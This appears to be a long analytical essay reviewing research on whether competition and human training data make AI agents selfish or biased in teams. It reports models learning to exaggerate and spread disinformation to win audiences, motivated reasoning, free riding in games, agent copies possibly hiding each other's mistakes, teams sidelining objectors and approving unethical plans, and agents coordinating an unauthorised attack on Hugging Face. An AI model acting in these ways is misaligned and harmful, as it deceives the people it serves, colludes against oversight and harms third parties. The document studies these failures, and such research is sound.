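A firm might run fifty copies of one model on an engineering project and later decide whether to keep the model or buy another. The decision affects all fifty copies alike, so none can leave more descendants by holding back the others. Selection at this stage favours whatever helps the team. A self-referring goal left over from earlier training could still cause trouble, for instance if a copy refused to hand over a task it wanted to finish itself. The firm should also be careful about letting one copy check another's work, because if the copies share an interest in keeping the model in use, they have a reason to hide each other's mistakes.

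In a second project, two firms each supply their own model and split the proceeds equally. One firm's model has a method that would add 10 to the project's value, but keeping it secret would be worth 8 to the firm. Sharing it would earn the firm only 5, so the firm has a reason to prefer models that withhold such methods, even though withholding this one leaves the two firms 2 worse off in total. The model could withhold the method out of loyalty to its owner, without having any selfish goal. A human engineer lent to the project by the firm would face the same pressure.

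The two firms could agree on a payment for the method. They could also adapt an idea from Shulman, who imagined distrustful countries inspecting each other with joint teams of uploads. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved version would stop them from carrying secrets home. Resetting the two models after each session would make sharing safer, as long as the finished product did not reveal the method. The kind of merger Wei Dai describes would be harder, because he points out that an AI system which people can shut down or change could not merge with one that is not under the same kind of control, and neither firm is likely to give up control of its model.

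A third firm starts with ten copies and retrains each one on its own results. The copies start with a relatedness of 1 but begin to differ after the first round. If the firm then replaces the five lowest scorers with copies of the five highest, an agent that takes credit for a teammate's work can survive at that teammate's expense. The team now resembles a body with a tumour, and the third premise holds.

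The firm could make the ten agents identical again by combining what they had learned into one set of weights. But if each agent had learned only from its own score, all ten could end up taking credit for each other's work, just as both copies in the prisoner's dilemma learned to defect. Scoring the whole team would remove that incentive, though the firm would then have to work out which agent had helped, which is the problem Ngo raised.

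## What competition and human data each do to language models

Waibel's robots began with random connections, so any selfishness they evolved must have come from the experiment. A language model has already learned habits from human writing before any competitive training begins. If it behaves selfishly afterwards, the cause may be the competition or the human writing it learned from.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat competition and human data as separate ways for an AI system to acquire a bad disposition. They think human evolution plausibly favoured aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders. Competition could produce the same traits in AI systems if developers choose systems by their performance relative to others, or give them opposed goals, such as controlling the same limited resource. Human data could produce similar traits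 without competition, because models learn from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of their answers.

For example, negotiators often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Suppose one AI agent needs a computer mainly by day and another needs it mainly by night. If both have copied this human error, they may argue over an equal share of every hour, even though each could have nearly all the hours it wants.

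The remedy for selfishness depends on where it comes from. If competition makes agents selfish, a developer can change how they are scored, but agents that learn selfishness from human text will bring it into a team however the developer scores the team's work. Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether the difference would survive further training. They say such questions are largely unanswered.

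### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote two versions of each text, which was a sales pitch for an electronic product, a campaign statement or a social media post about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who chose between the versions. Training made the model more likely to write the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about both versions.

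Each trained model then competed against its original self on new items, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% and 2.6% |
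| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% and 7.2%; populism: 26.7% and 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% and 6.4%; populism: 23.0% and 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% and 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% and 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% and 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% and 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80. The sales pitches improved for real people as well as simulated customers. Real people chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

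The paper's abstract combines results from two election runs, which makes the rise in disinformation look smaller, relative to the votes gained, than it was in either run. It pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. Vote share rose by only 2.4 points in the Qwen run, and disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent in the Llama run.

Some of the other increases are too small to mean much. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 per cent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13. GPT-4o flagged 7 of the original model's pitches in one check and 10 in another, so part of the change could be noise. El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populism and misrepresentation again rose by almost a fifth on average, while disinformation in elections did not change on average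 and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The more reliable finding is that a model can learn to exaggerate when doing so pleases its audience. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch invented details. Hendrycks expects that agents that merely appear useful will spread for the same reason.

It is harder to say how much competition contributed. The two versions came from one model, and neither could do anything to the other. The model would probably also have learned to exaggerate if the audience had marked each pitch out of ten and training had favoured high marks. El and Zou compared their models before and after training, which measures the effect of the whole procedure. To isolate the effect of competition, an experimenter would also have to train a model on pitches judged one at a time. Another model, trained on versions picked at random, would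 show whether practice alone makes the messages less accurate.

The experiment also concerns harm to the audience, not to other agents. It could still matter for an AI team that has a manager. If a managing model picks the most convincing of several reports and training rewards the agent that wrote it, the agents have the same reason to exaggerate as the sales models did. They would be acting much like the employees Milgrom and Roberts described, who slant what they tell their managers.

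### Reinforcement learning without a rival

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found one-sided reasoning in models trained without a rival. They used reinforcement learning to give each of several copies of Llama 3 8B a fixed preference. One copy was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. Each of the others was rewarded for always recommending one type of option, either the safer one, the riskier one, the one with an immediate payoff or the one with a delayed payoff. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, reasoning in writing before each one, and training made the best answers more likely and the worst less likely.

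The researchers then gave each model written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. For example, if a model had been trained to take immediate gains, they told it to choose whatever brought the most benefit in the long run. As training went on, the models followed these principles less often, and in their reasoning they increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit the answer they had learned to give. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead to action against racism.

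Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: stressing the points in favour of a conclusion one already wants and playing down the rest. The model trained to prefer safe options and the one trained to prefer risky options both did it, in opposite directions. A human preference for or against risk could not explain both results, so the reward must have determined which conclusion each model defended. The habit of defending a conclusion may still have come from human text, in which people often justify what they have already decided.

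This result bears on Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reason one-sidedly because they evolved to persuade others. The reward in these experiments depended on the answers, with no direct pressure on the reasoning, so a language model can argue one-sidedly without anyone rewarding it for persuading.

A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. On 50 examples that one of the researchers also scored, the two agreed exactly 27 times and came within one point of each other 46 times. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model. Their main instructions asked most of the models to say which answer they thought was correct before working through the principles, which encourages them to justify that answer afterward. When the researchers dropped that step, the models obeyed more often, though obedience still declined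 with training in most cases.

The training was extreme as well, because every example rewarded behaviour that the later principles forbade. A developer's data would more likely contain a small share of such examples, and Howe and Carroll leave open what effect that would have. In a team, an agent that had always been rewarded for finishing quickly might respond to a request to wait for a safety check by finding reasons why that particular check was unnecessary.

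### Why reasoning models contribute less

Free riding is closer to what the objection predicts, and some language models do it readily. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 100 points and chose whether to keep them or put them into a common fund, which was doubled and divided equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets only 50 back from that contribution, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200.

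Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They also had the models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players could give 100 points to the other, who would receive double. Out of 100 trials, the models co-operated this often:

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
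|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 and 20 | 95 and 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 and 2 | 96 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 and 93 | 100 and 96 |

The free riding harmed whole groups. Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Free riders did best within each group, but groups with more of them did worse, as in the earlier example of Price's equation.

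Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in a longer game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Contributions grew by 60 per cent before being shared out. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, while the four ordinary models never gave that little.

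The extra calculation that reasoning models do before each choice could explain the difference, and so could the reinforcement learning their developers used to train them to reason well. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't separate these explanations because the models differ in both ways.

Li and Shirado separated the effect of reasoning from that of training by asking GPT-4o to reason in steps without changing its parameters. Its rate of co-operation fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent when it used 15 steps, and most of the drop happened by five or six. Reasoning can therefore reduce co-operation without any change in training. When they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, co-operation fell by more than half. That result is weaker evidence, because a model may treat a request to reconsider as a hint that its answer was wrong, and nearly all its first answers were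 co-operative, so changing them would lower co-operation.

But explicit reasoning does not always reduce co-operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet co-operated almost as often with extended thinking on as with it off. In the longer game, o3-mini contributed more tokens when it reasoned harder, averaging 9.3 at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3 co-operated little in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning.

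The effect of calculation probably depends on the model's goal. In one trial, GPT-4o set itself a series of steps that ended with securing its own self-interest, although its instructions gave it no such aim. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also specified no goal, yet o1-mini's stated reason for giving nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff. Game theory textbooks usually assume that players have this goal, so a model that recognises the game may be reproducing the textbook solution. Its apparent selfishness would then come from human writing.

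Calculation alone can therefore explain the fall in GPT-4o. Neither study trained any models, so neither can show how much reward contributed in o1 and the other reasoning models. Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning methods carry over a win-or-lose approach from poker programs, for which researchers developed related techniques. This seems unlikely, because developers typically reward reasoning models for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where no opponent loses when the model succeeds.

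Human data may also explain the generosity. Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models co-operate because developers trained them on human feedback, which favours considerate answers. They also cite work in which language models chose co-operative options after researchers told them to care about others. Developers would normally tell a team of AI agents its goal, so a model that free rides among strangers with no stated goal may work well once it has one. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

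High contributions do not guarantee a good result either. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 a group would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment must account for the shortfall, because contributions can only increase the group's total. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so the group lost four. Hammond and colleagues accept that groups often need to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness a crude way to do it.

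### Biases that remain after retraining

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines which stage gives models their human-like errors of judgement.

They tested for 32 biases with pairs of questions that differed only in a detail meant to mislead. In one version of the anchoring test, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate to some purpose. In the other, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. If mentioning 74 per cent raised the answer, the model got a positive score, up to a maximum of 1.

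The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that developed different biases after instruction tuning. They differed, for example, in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, tuning raised T5's belief-bias score from −0.03 to 0.50 but lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

To test whether the tuning examples caused the biases, Itzhak and colleagues then swapped them, so that each model learned from the examples first used for the other. A model's overall pattern of biases depended more on which pretrained model it came from than on which examples it had learned from. Repeating the tuning with different random starting conditions changed the scores only a little. The researchers found the same result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

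This suggests that pretraining makes a model prone to certain biases and that later tuning brings them out. However, OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from, so the measured effect of pretraining includes all those differences. Both models also scored close to zero for belief bias before tuning. They may have had a hidden tendency towards it, as the researchers think, or they may have been too poor at following the questions to show any consistent pattern. Training one design on two different bodies of text would give clearer evidence, but Itzhak and colleagues consider that too expensive to be realistic.

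Even so, pretraining and instruction tuning both reward a model for matching text, not for beating other models, so these biases appeared in models that had never competed.

### A preference for model-written text

Language models also tend to prefer text written by other language models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items such as products and academic papers, with one described by a person and the other by a model. Human research assistants also chose, without knowing who had written each description. The models picked the model-written description more often than the people did. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI systems making such choices in an economy could disadvantage people in general.

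Using human choices as the standard can make models seem biased when they are only better judges, because a model-written description may really be clearer and the models may notice this more reliably than the research assistants. But if the preference is a matter of style, it could hurt a mixed team, since the AI members might undervalue a human colleague's good advice because of how she writes.

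Hammond and Axelrod's simulated agents evolved to favour their own colour because neighbours of the same colour were often relatives. If competition between models had produced similar favouritism, each model should prefer text from its own copies to text from a rival. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) breaks down the results of *AI-AI Bias* by the model that wrote each text and the model that chose, and reports no detectable preference of this kind. It cites earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported that models used as evaluators do favour their own output, so whether models show this preference may depend on the task.

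A shared taste is easier to explain by what the models have in common, such as similar training text and tuning methods. It would also make models from different companies favor each other's work over a person's. That would be unfair to people, but it wouldn't make the members of an all-AI team rivals. It could, however, make them too ready to accept each other's mistakes.

The same preference may have affected the results for sales and elections. El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may favour messages that match its own style, so their models may have partly learned to sound like GPT-4o-mini. The test with real customers suggests that the models learned more than style matching, at least in sales.

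### How much each experiment can attribute to competition

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they can attribute to competition |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Trained models on whichever of two messages an audience preferred | The joint effect of rivalry and of seeking approval |
| Howe and Carroll | Rewarded a fixed type of answer | Nothing, since no model had a rival |
| Li and Shirado | How much a model reasoned, and which models played together | Nothing about training, since the games came after it |
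| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Which model played | Nothing about training, for the same reason |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Which examples a pretrained model learned from | Nothing, since the models learned by imitation |
| Laurito and colleagues | Who had written the text | Nothing, since they tested finished models |

To answer Hammond and colleagues' question, researchers would start with several copies of one pretrained model. They would train some copies to improve their own results and others to increase their lead over rivals, and leave the rest unchanged. Any selfishness in the unchanged copies would have come from earlier training. Competition would account for any difference between the two trained groups.

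A bias copied from human text supports the prediction that AI systems will be biased, but not the evolutionary explanation. People may have evolved the bias, but a model would copy it just as well if they had learned it.

Competition could remove some of these inherited biases. An agent that anchors on the first number it hears will negotiate badly against an opponent who opens with an extreme offer. If a developer kept the agents that negotiated best, anchoring would tend to disappear, but any willingness to mislead the other side might spread.

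## Why teams of AI agents fail today

The objection's fourth premise is that selfishness and bias would be strong enough to spoil teamwork. Teams of language-model agents already write software and analyse companies, and they often fail, but a failure supports the premise only if selfishness or bias caused it. Self-interest is a plausible cause when an agent had something of its own to gain, and bias is plausible when an agent kept making a mistake it had the information to avoid. If the failures stop once the agents have the right information or a better division of the work, the cause was how the team was organised.

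### When one agent does better than a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a manager assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, the agents had a manager but could also message each other.

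| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team | Change relative to a single agent, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

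Financial analysis suited teams because the agents could work in parallel. One read the news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on the business, and the manager combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team divided the same task among three agents, but only the work of the agent that made the wall was necessary. Of the other two, one researched the recipe and one checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

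Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and messages used up part of it. Teams with a manager took 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for an agent working alone. Equal budgets allow a fair test of organisation, but they leave out the main economic argument for AI teams, that a developer can cheaply add copies, each with its own budget. A bigger budget might have recovered some of the loss in Minecraft, though the extra agents would still have had little to do.

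Averaged over the six sets of tasks, single agents succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time and teams with a manager 43.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. But on the office tasks, debating agents did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The statistical evidence for the effect also weakened when the researchers allowed for results on the same set of tasks being related.

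They sorted the errors into contradictions, numerical mistakes, omitted context and failures of coordination, such as misread messages or clashing assignments. Coordination failures were rare in teams with a manager (1.8 per cent) and in debating teams (3.2 per cent), but rose to 12.4 per cent when agents had both a manager and direct messages. Selfishness is not one of these categories, but the sorting could not have revealed it, because an agent that left out a fact on purpose would count as having omitted context.

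### Labels that suggest a motive

The same difficulty affects a widely used catalogue of team failures, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that they drew it from 1,642 records of seven systems at work. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42 per cent of the failures came from poor specification, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent came from "inter-agent misalignment", meaning that agents lost track of what their teammates knew or intended. The rest involved checking the work badly or stopping too early.

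*LumiMAS* (2025) lists some of the catalogue's more specific labels, including "information withholding" and "ignored other agent's input". These labels describe only what an agent did, so an agent that doesn't realise its teammate needs a fact gets the same label as one that deliberately withholds it. Agents in such systems normally share one task and have no individual score, so ignorance is a more likely explanation than selfishness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates agents that "fail incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals. Many of the failures it selects are incompetent ones.

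One way to test whether missing information causes a failure is to supply the information and see whether the failure stops. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies teams in which each agent is right but the combined result is wrong. For example, two agents could each book the last free hour on a machine because both checked the calendar before either had booked. The failures persisted when the researchers varied how the models ran, but stopped when the system kept track of the missing information. An up-to-date calendar would not have stopped a selfish agent that was willing to take the hour from a teammate.

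*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as more people join in. The paper measures how much independent evidence each extra agent adds, not how hard agents work. That amount falls when agents give the same answers or make the same mistakes. Suppose a team averages its members' estimates, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.3. Ten agents are then as accurate as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are only as accurate as about 3.3, even though no agent has reduced its effort. Systematic shared errors, such as those that copies of a model pick up in pretraining, count as bias.

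Variety in a team of AI agents helps only if the team listens to the member who is right. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recommends teams whose members reason differently, using peptic ulcers as an example. Most researchers came to blame stomach acid after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters stuck with the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. However, when Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of AI models on web research, mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points.

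### Teams that outvote their expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI teams listen to their experts. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent an expert's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's answer was whatever most members favoured. The teams' rankings contained 79 per cent more error than the expert's, and 82 per cent more when the researchers told the teams who the expert was. In a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the corresponding figures were 56 and 59 per cent.

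Judging by the transcripts, teams seem to fall short of their expert because members compromise. In one discussion, the expert argued against moving a heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. A teammate praised these points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams did significantly worse the more their members compromised. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

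This behaviour is a bias because the agents knew whose judgement to trust but kept giving it too little weight, with nothing to gain from doing so. But it is almost the opposite of the overconfidence that competition might produce. Even the experts sometimes gave way, and their teams did worse when this happened. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable caused the problem, though they did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training. They also cite earlier research in which human groups did as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was. If that comparison holds, AI teams have a weakness that human teams lack and that competition did not cause.

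Another exercise resembled Stasser and Titus's, with the decisive facts divided among the members. The teams' error was 66 per cent above the expert baseline when nobody knew who held which facts. Once the researchers told them, it was 17 per cent above, a gap no larger than the measurement uncertainty. Most of that failure therefore came from limited communication.

These exercises used small, inexpensive models. Pappu and colleagues also gave academic questions to teams that included more capable models, and report that the teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member. That "best member" is an imaginary agent that is right whenever anyone on the team is, which is a very high standard. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one of them would be right 68 per cent of the time.

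On four of the five sets of questions, the teams scored within 2 points of the best single model, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions in each set. They were far behind only in mathematics, where they scored 63 per cent against its 73.5. When the researchers told the teams which agent was most expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four sets. No real team would have such a reliable hint, but the result shows that agents can defer to a better-informed teammate at least some of the time.

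### Work that nobody checks as a whole

The AI teams that Shen and colleagues studied were more effective than single agents but behaved less ethically. The researchers based 10 of their 12 tasks on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of copies of the model proposed to find customers in poor areas and sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

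An AI model graded these proposals, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the standard of ethics. The two software tasks had more direct measures. One asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the researchers counted the cases it missed. On the business tasks, single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78 per cent of the ethical gap remained without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 against 0.72 for those from single agents.

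Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the teams split up their work. An agent that searched the web or projected profits saw only its own part, so nobody kept track of whether the whole plan was ethical. A single agent working alone saw the whole problem. Some team members objected, but others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible. It asked a teammate for approval, and the teammate gave it without comment, despite having written a more balanced program itself.

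The agents that cut objectors out of a discussion were trying to finish the jobs they had been given. This resembles human office politics, but the agents had no promotion or separate score to gain. The silent approval may reflect the same readiness to agree that Pappu and colleagues found. Both behaviors would mainly harm the bank's customers and the public. The team served its client well, so this is a failure of safety more than of teamwork.

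A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reduced the problem on some tasks but not others. The ethical gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommendation task. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), had argued that better models would not be enough to prevent every kind of team failure. The news result is consistent with that, but the other results show that better models can prevent some failures. Even Opus 4.5 is now an old model, so current teams may fail less often or in different ways.

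### Sorting the failures by cause

| Failure | Source | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up work that has to be done in order | Kim and colleagues | Division of labour |
| Passing on errors that no teammate could check | Kim and colleagues | Limited communication |
| Correct pieces of work that conflict | *Global Coherence* | Limited communication |
| Repeating each other's mistakes | *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Bias, if the mistakes are systematic |
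| Giving a known expert too little weight | Pappu and colleagues | Bias |
| Failing to combine scattered facts | Pappu and colleagues | Mostly limited communication |
| Losing sight of ethical limits | Shen and colleagues | Division of labour |
| Cutting out teammates who object | Shen and colleagues | Probably division of labour |
| Approving a teammate's bad work | Shen and colleagues | Possibly bias |
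| Withholding information or ignoring a teammate | *LumiMAS* | Unclear, but usually without a private gain |

A failure can belong in more than one row. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact.

Selfishness doesn't explain any of these failures well, but the agents had little opportunity to act selfishly. Reasoning models often kept their points in the public goods games described earlier, where each player had a separate payoff. Researchers could test whether these models would also free ride on a software team by giving each member a private computing budget that it could either use for the joint project or save.

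### What one bad member can do

The fourth premise also depends on how much damage a selfish agent would do. Pappu and colleagues gave one member of a team the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The team did hardly any worse because its tendency to compromise, which had diluted the expert's advice, also diluted the saboteur's.

That protection works only when the members all give opinions on the same question. Suppose instead that ten agents each do one step of a project, and every step has to be right. If nine agents never fail and the tenth spoils its step half the time, half the projects fail. The saboteur in the experiment also had no useful information to withhold. A selfish agent that was the only one to know an important fact could do more harm by withholding it than by arguing.

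Shen and colleagues tested conflicting aims by building 90 versions of their consultancy and telling some agents to ignore ethics. They looked for the versions that no other version beat on both business and ethics. In many of these, either all the agents had been told to ignore ethics or none had. The researchers suggest that shared aims help a team perform, which gives the fourth premise some support. But the agents told to ignore ethics were careless about outsiders and had no reason to exploit their teammates, so the experiment probably understates the harm of real rivalry.

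### Co-operation that the operator did not want

AI agents can also work together on a large scale without being asked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in an evaluation coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigators' figures, reported in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

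OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, so they had no assigned roles and no manager. Their co-operation is evidence against the idea that self-interest inevitably stops groups of AI agents from working together. It does not show that they were an efficient team, since nobody knows how many agents the attack would have needed with better organisation. Their co-operation in the attack was also a more serious failure for the operator than a team's disagreement about where to put a heater.

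### How developers score teams that train together

None of these studies trained agents to beat one another. Most of the teams were copies of one already trained model, and the mixed teams combined models that had never trained as a team. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what competitive training would do. Systems whose members learn together are the most relevant to that question.

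*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed work on such systems up to May 2026 and identified a type of reward in 51 of the works collected. Ten used a reward shared by the whole team, and 15 combined several kinds of reward. Seven rewarded good organisation, such as saving time by working in parallel, and only four rewarded agents individually. The rest rewarded things like success in a debate or in a particular role. Zhang chose the works by hand, so the counts don't show how common each method is. The survey also includes some systems trained through self-play or by having an attacker and a defender learn from each other, so developers sometimes train language models as opponents.

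Zhang considers Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public example of a commercial system that learned to coordinate a team of agents. Moonshot says the first version could direct up to 100 agents and its successor up to 300. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell tools in which several agents write software in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement on whether either company trains its agents to work together.

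A shared training reward can avoid the free riding that shared pay causes in Holmström's model. That free riding arises because a team has to divide its earnings among its members, whereas a developer can give every agent the full team score. In the earlier example of a team of ten, each agent would then choose an effort of 1 instead of 0.1. This works even if each agent is also penalized for its own effort, for example because training discourages long answers.

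A shared score does not show which agent helped, which is the problem Ngo raised. If nine agents solve a problem while the tenth does nothing, all ten receive the same reward, and training makes the tenth agent's idleness slightly more likely. Over many attempts, the idle agent should receive less reward on average than it would by helping, but the difference becomes harder to detect as the team grows and each member has less effect on the score. Only one work in Zhang's survey explicitly estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message.
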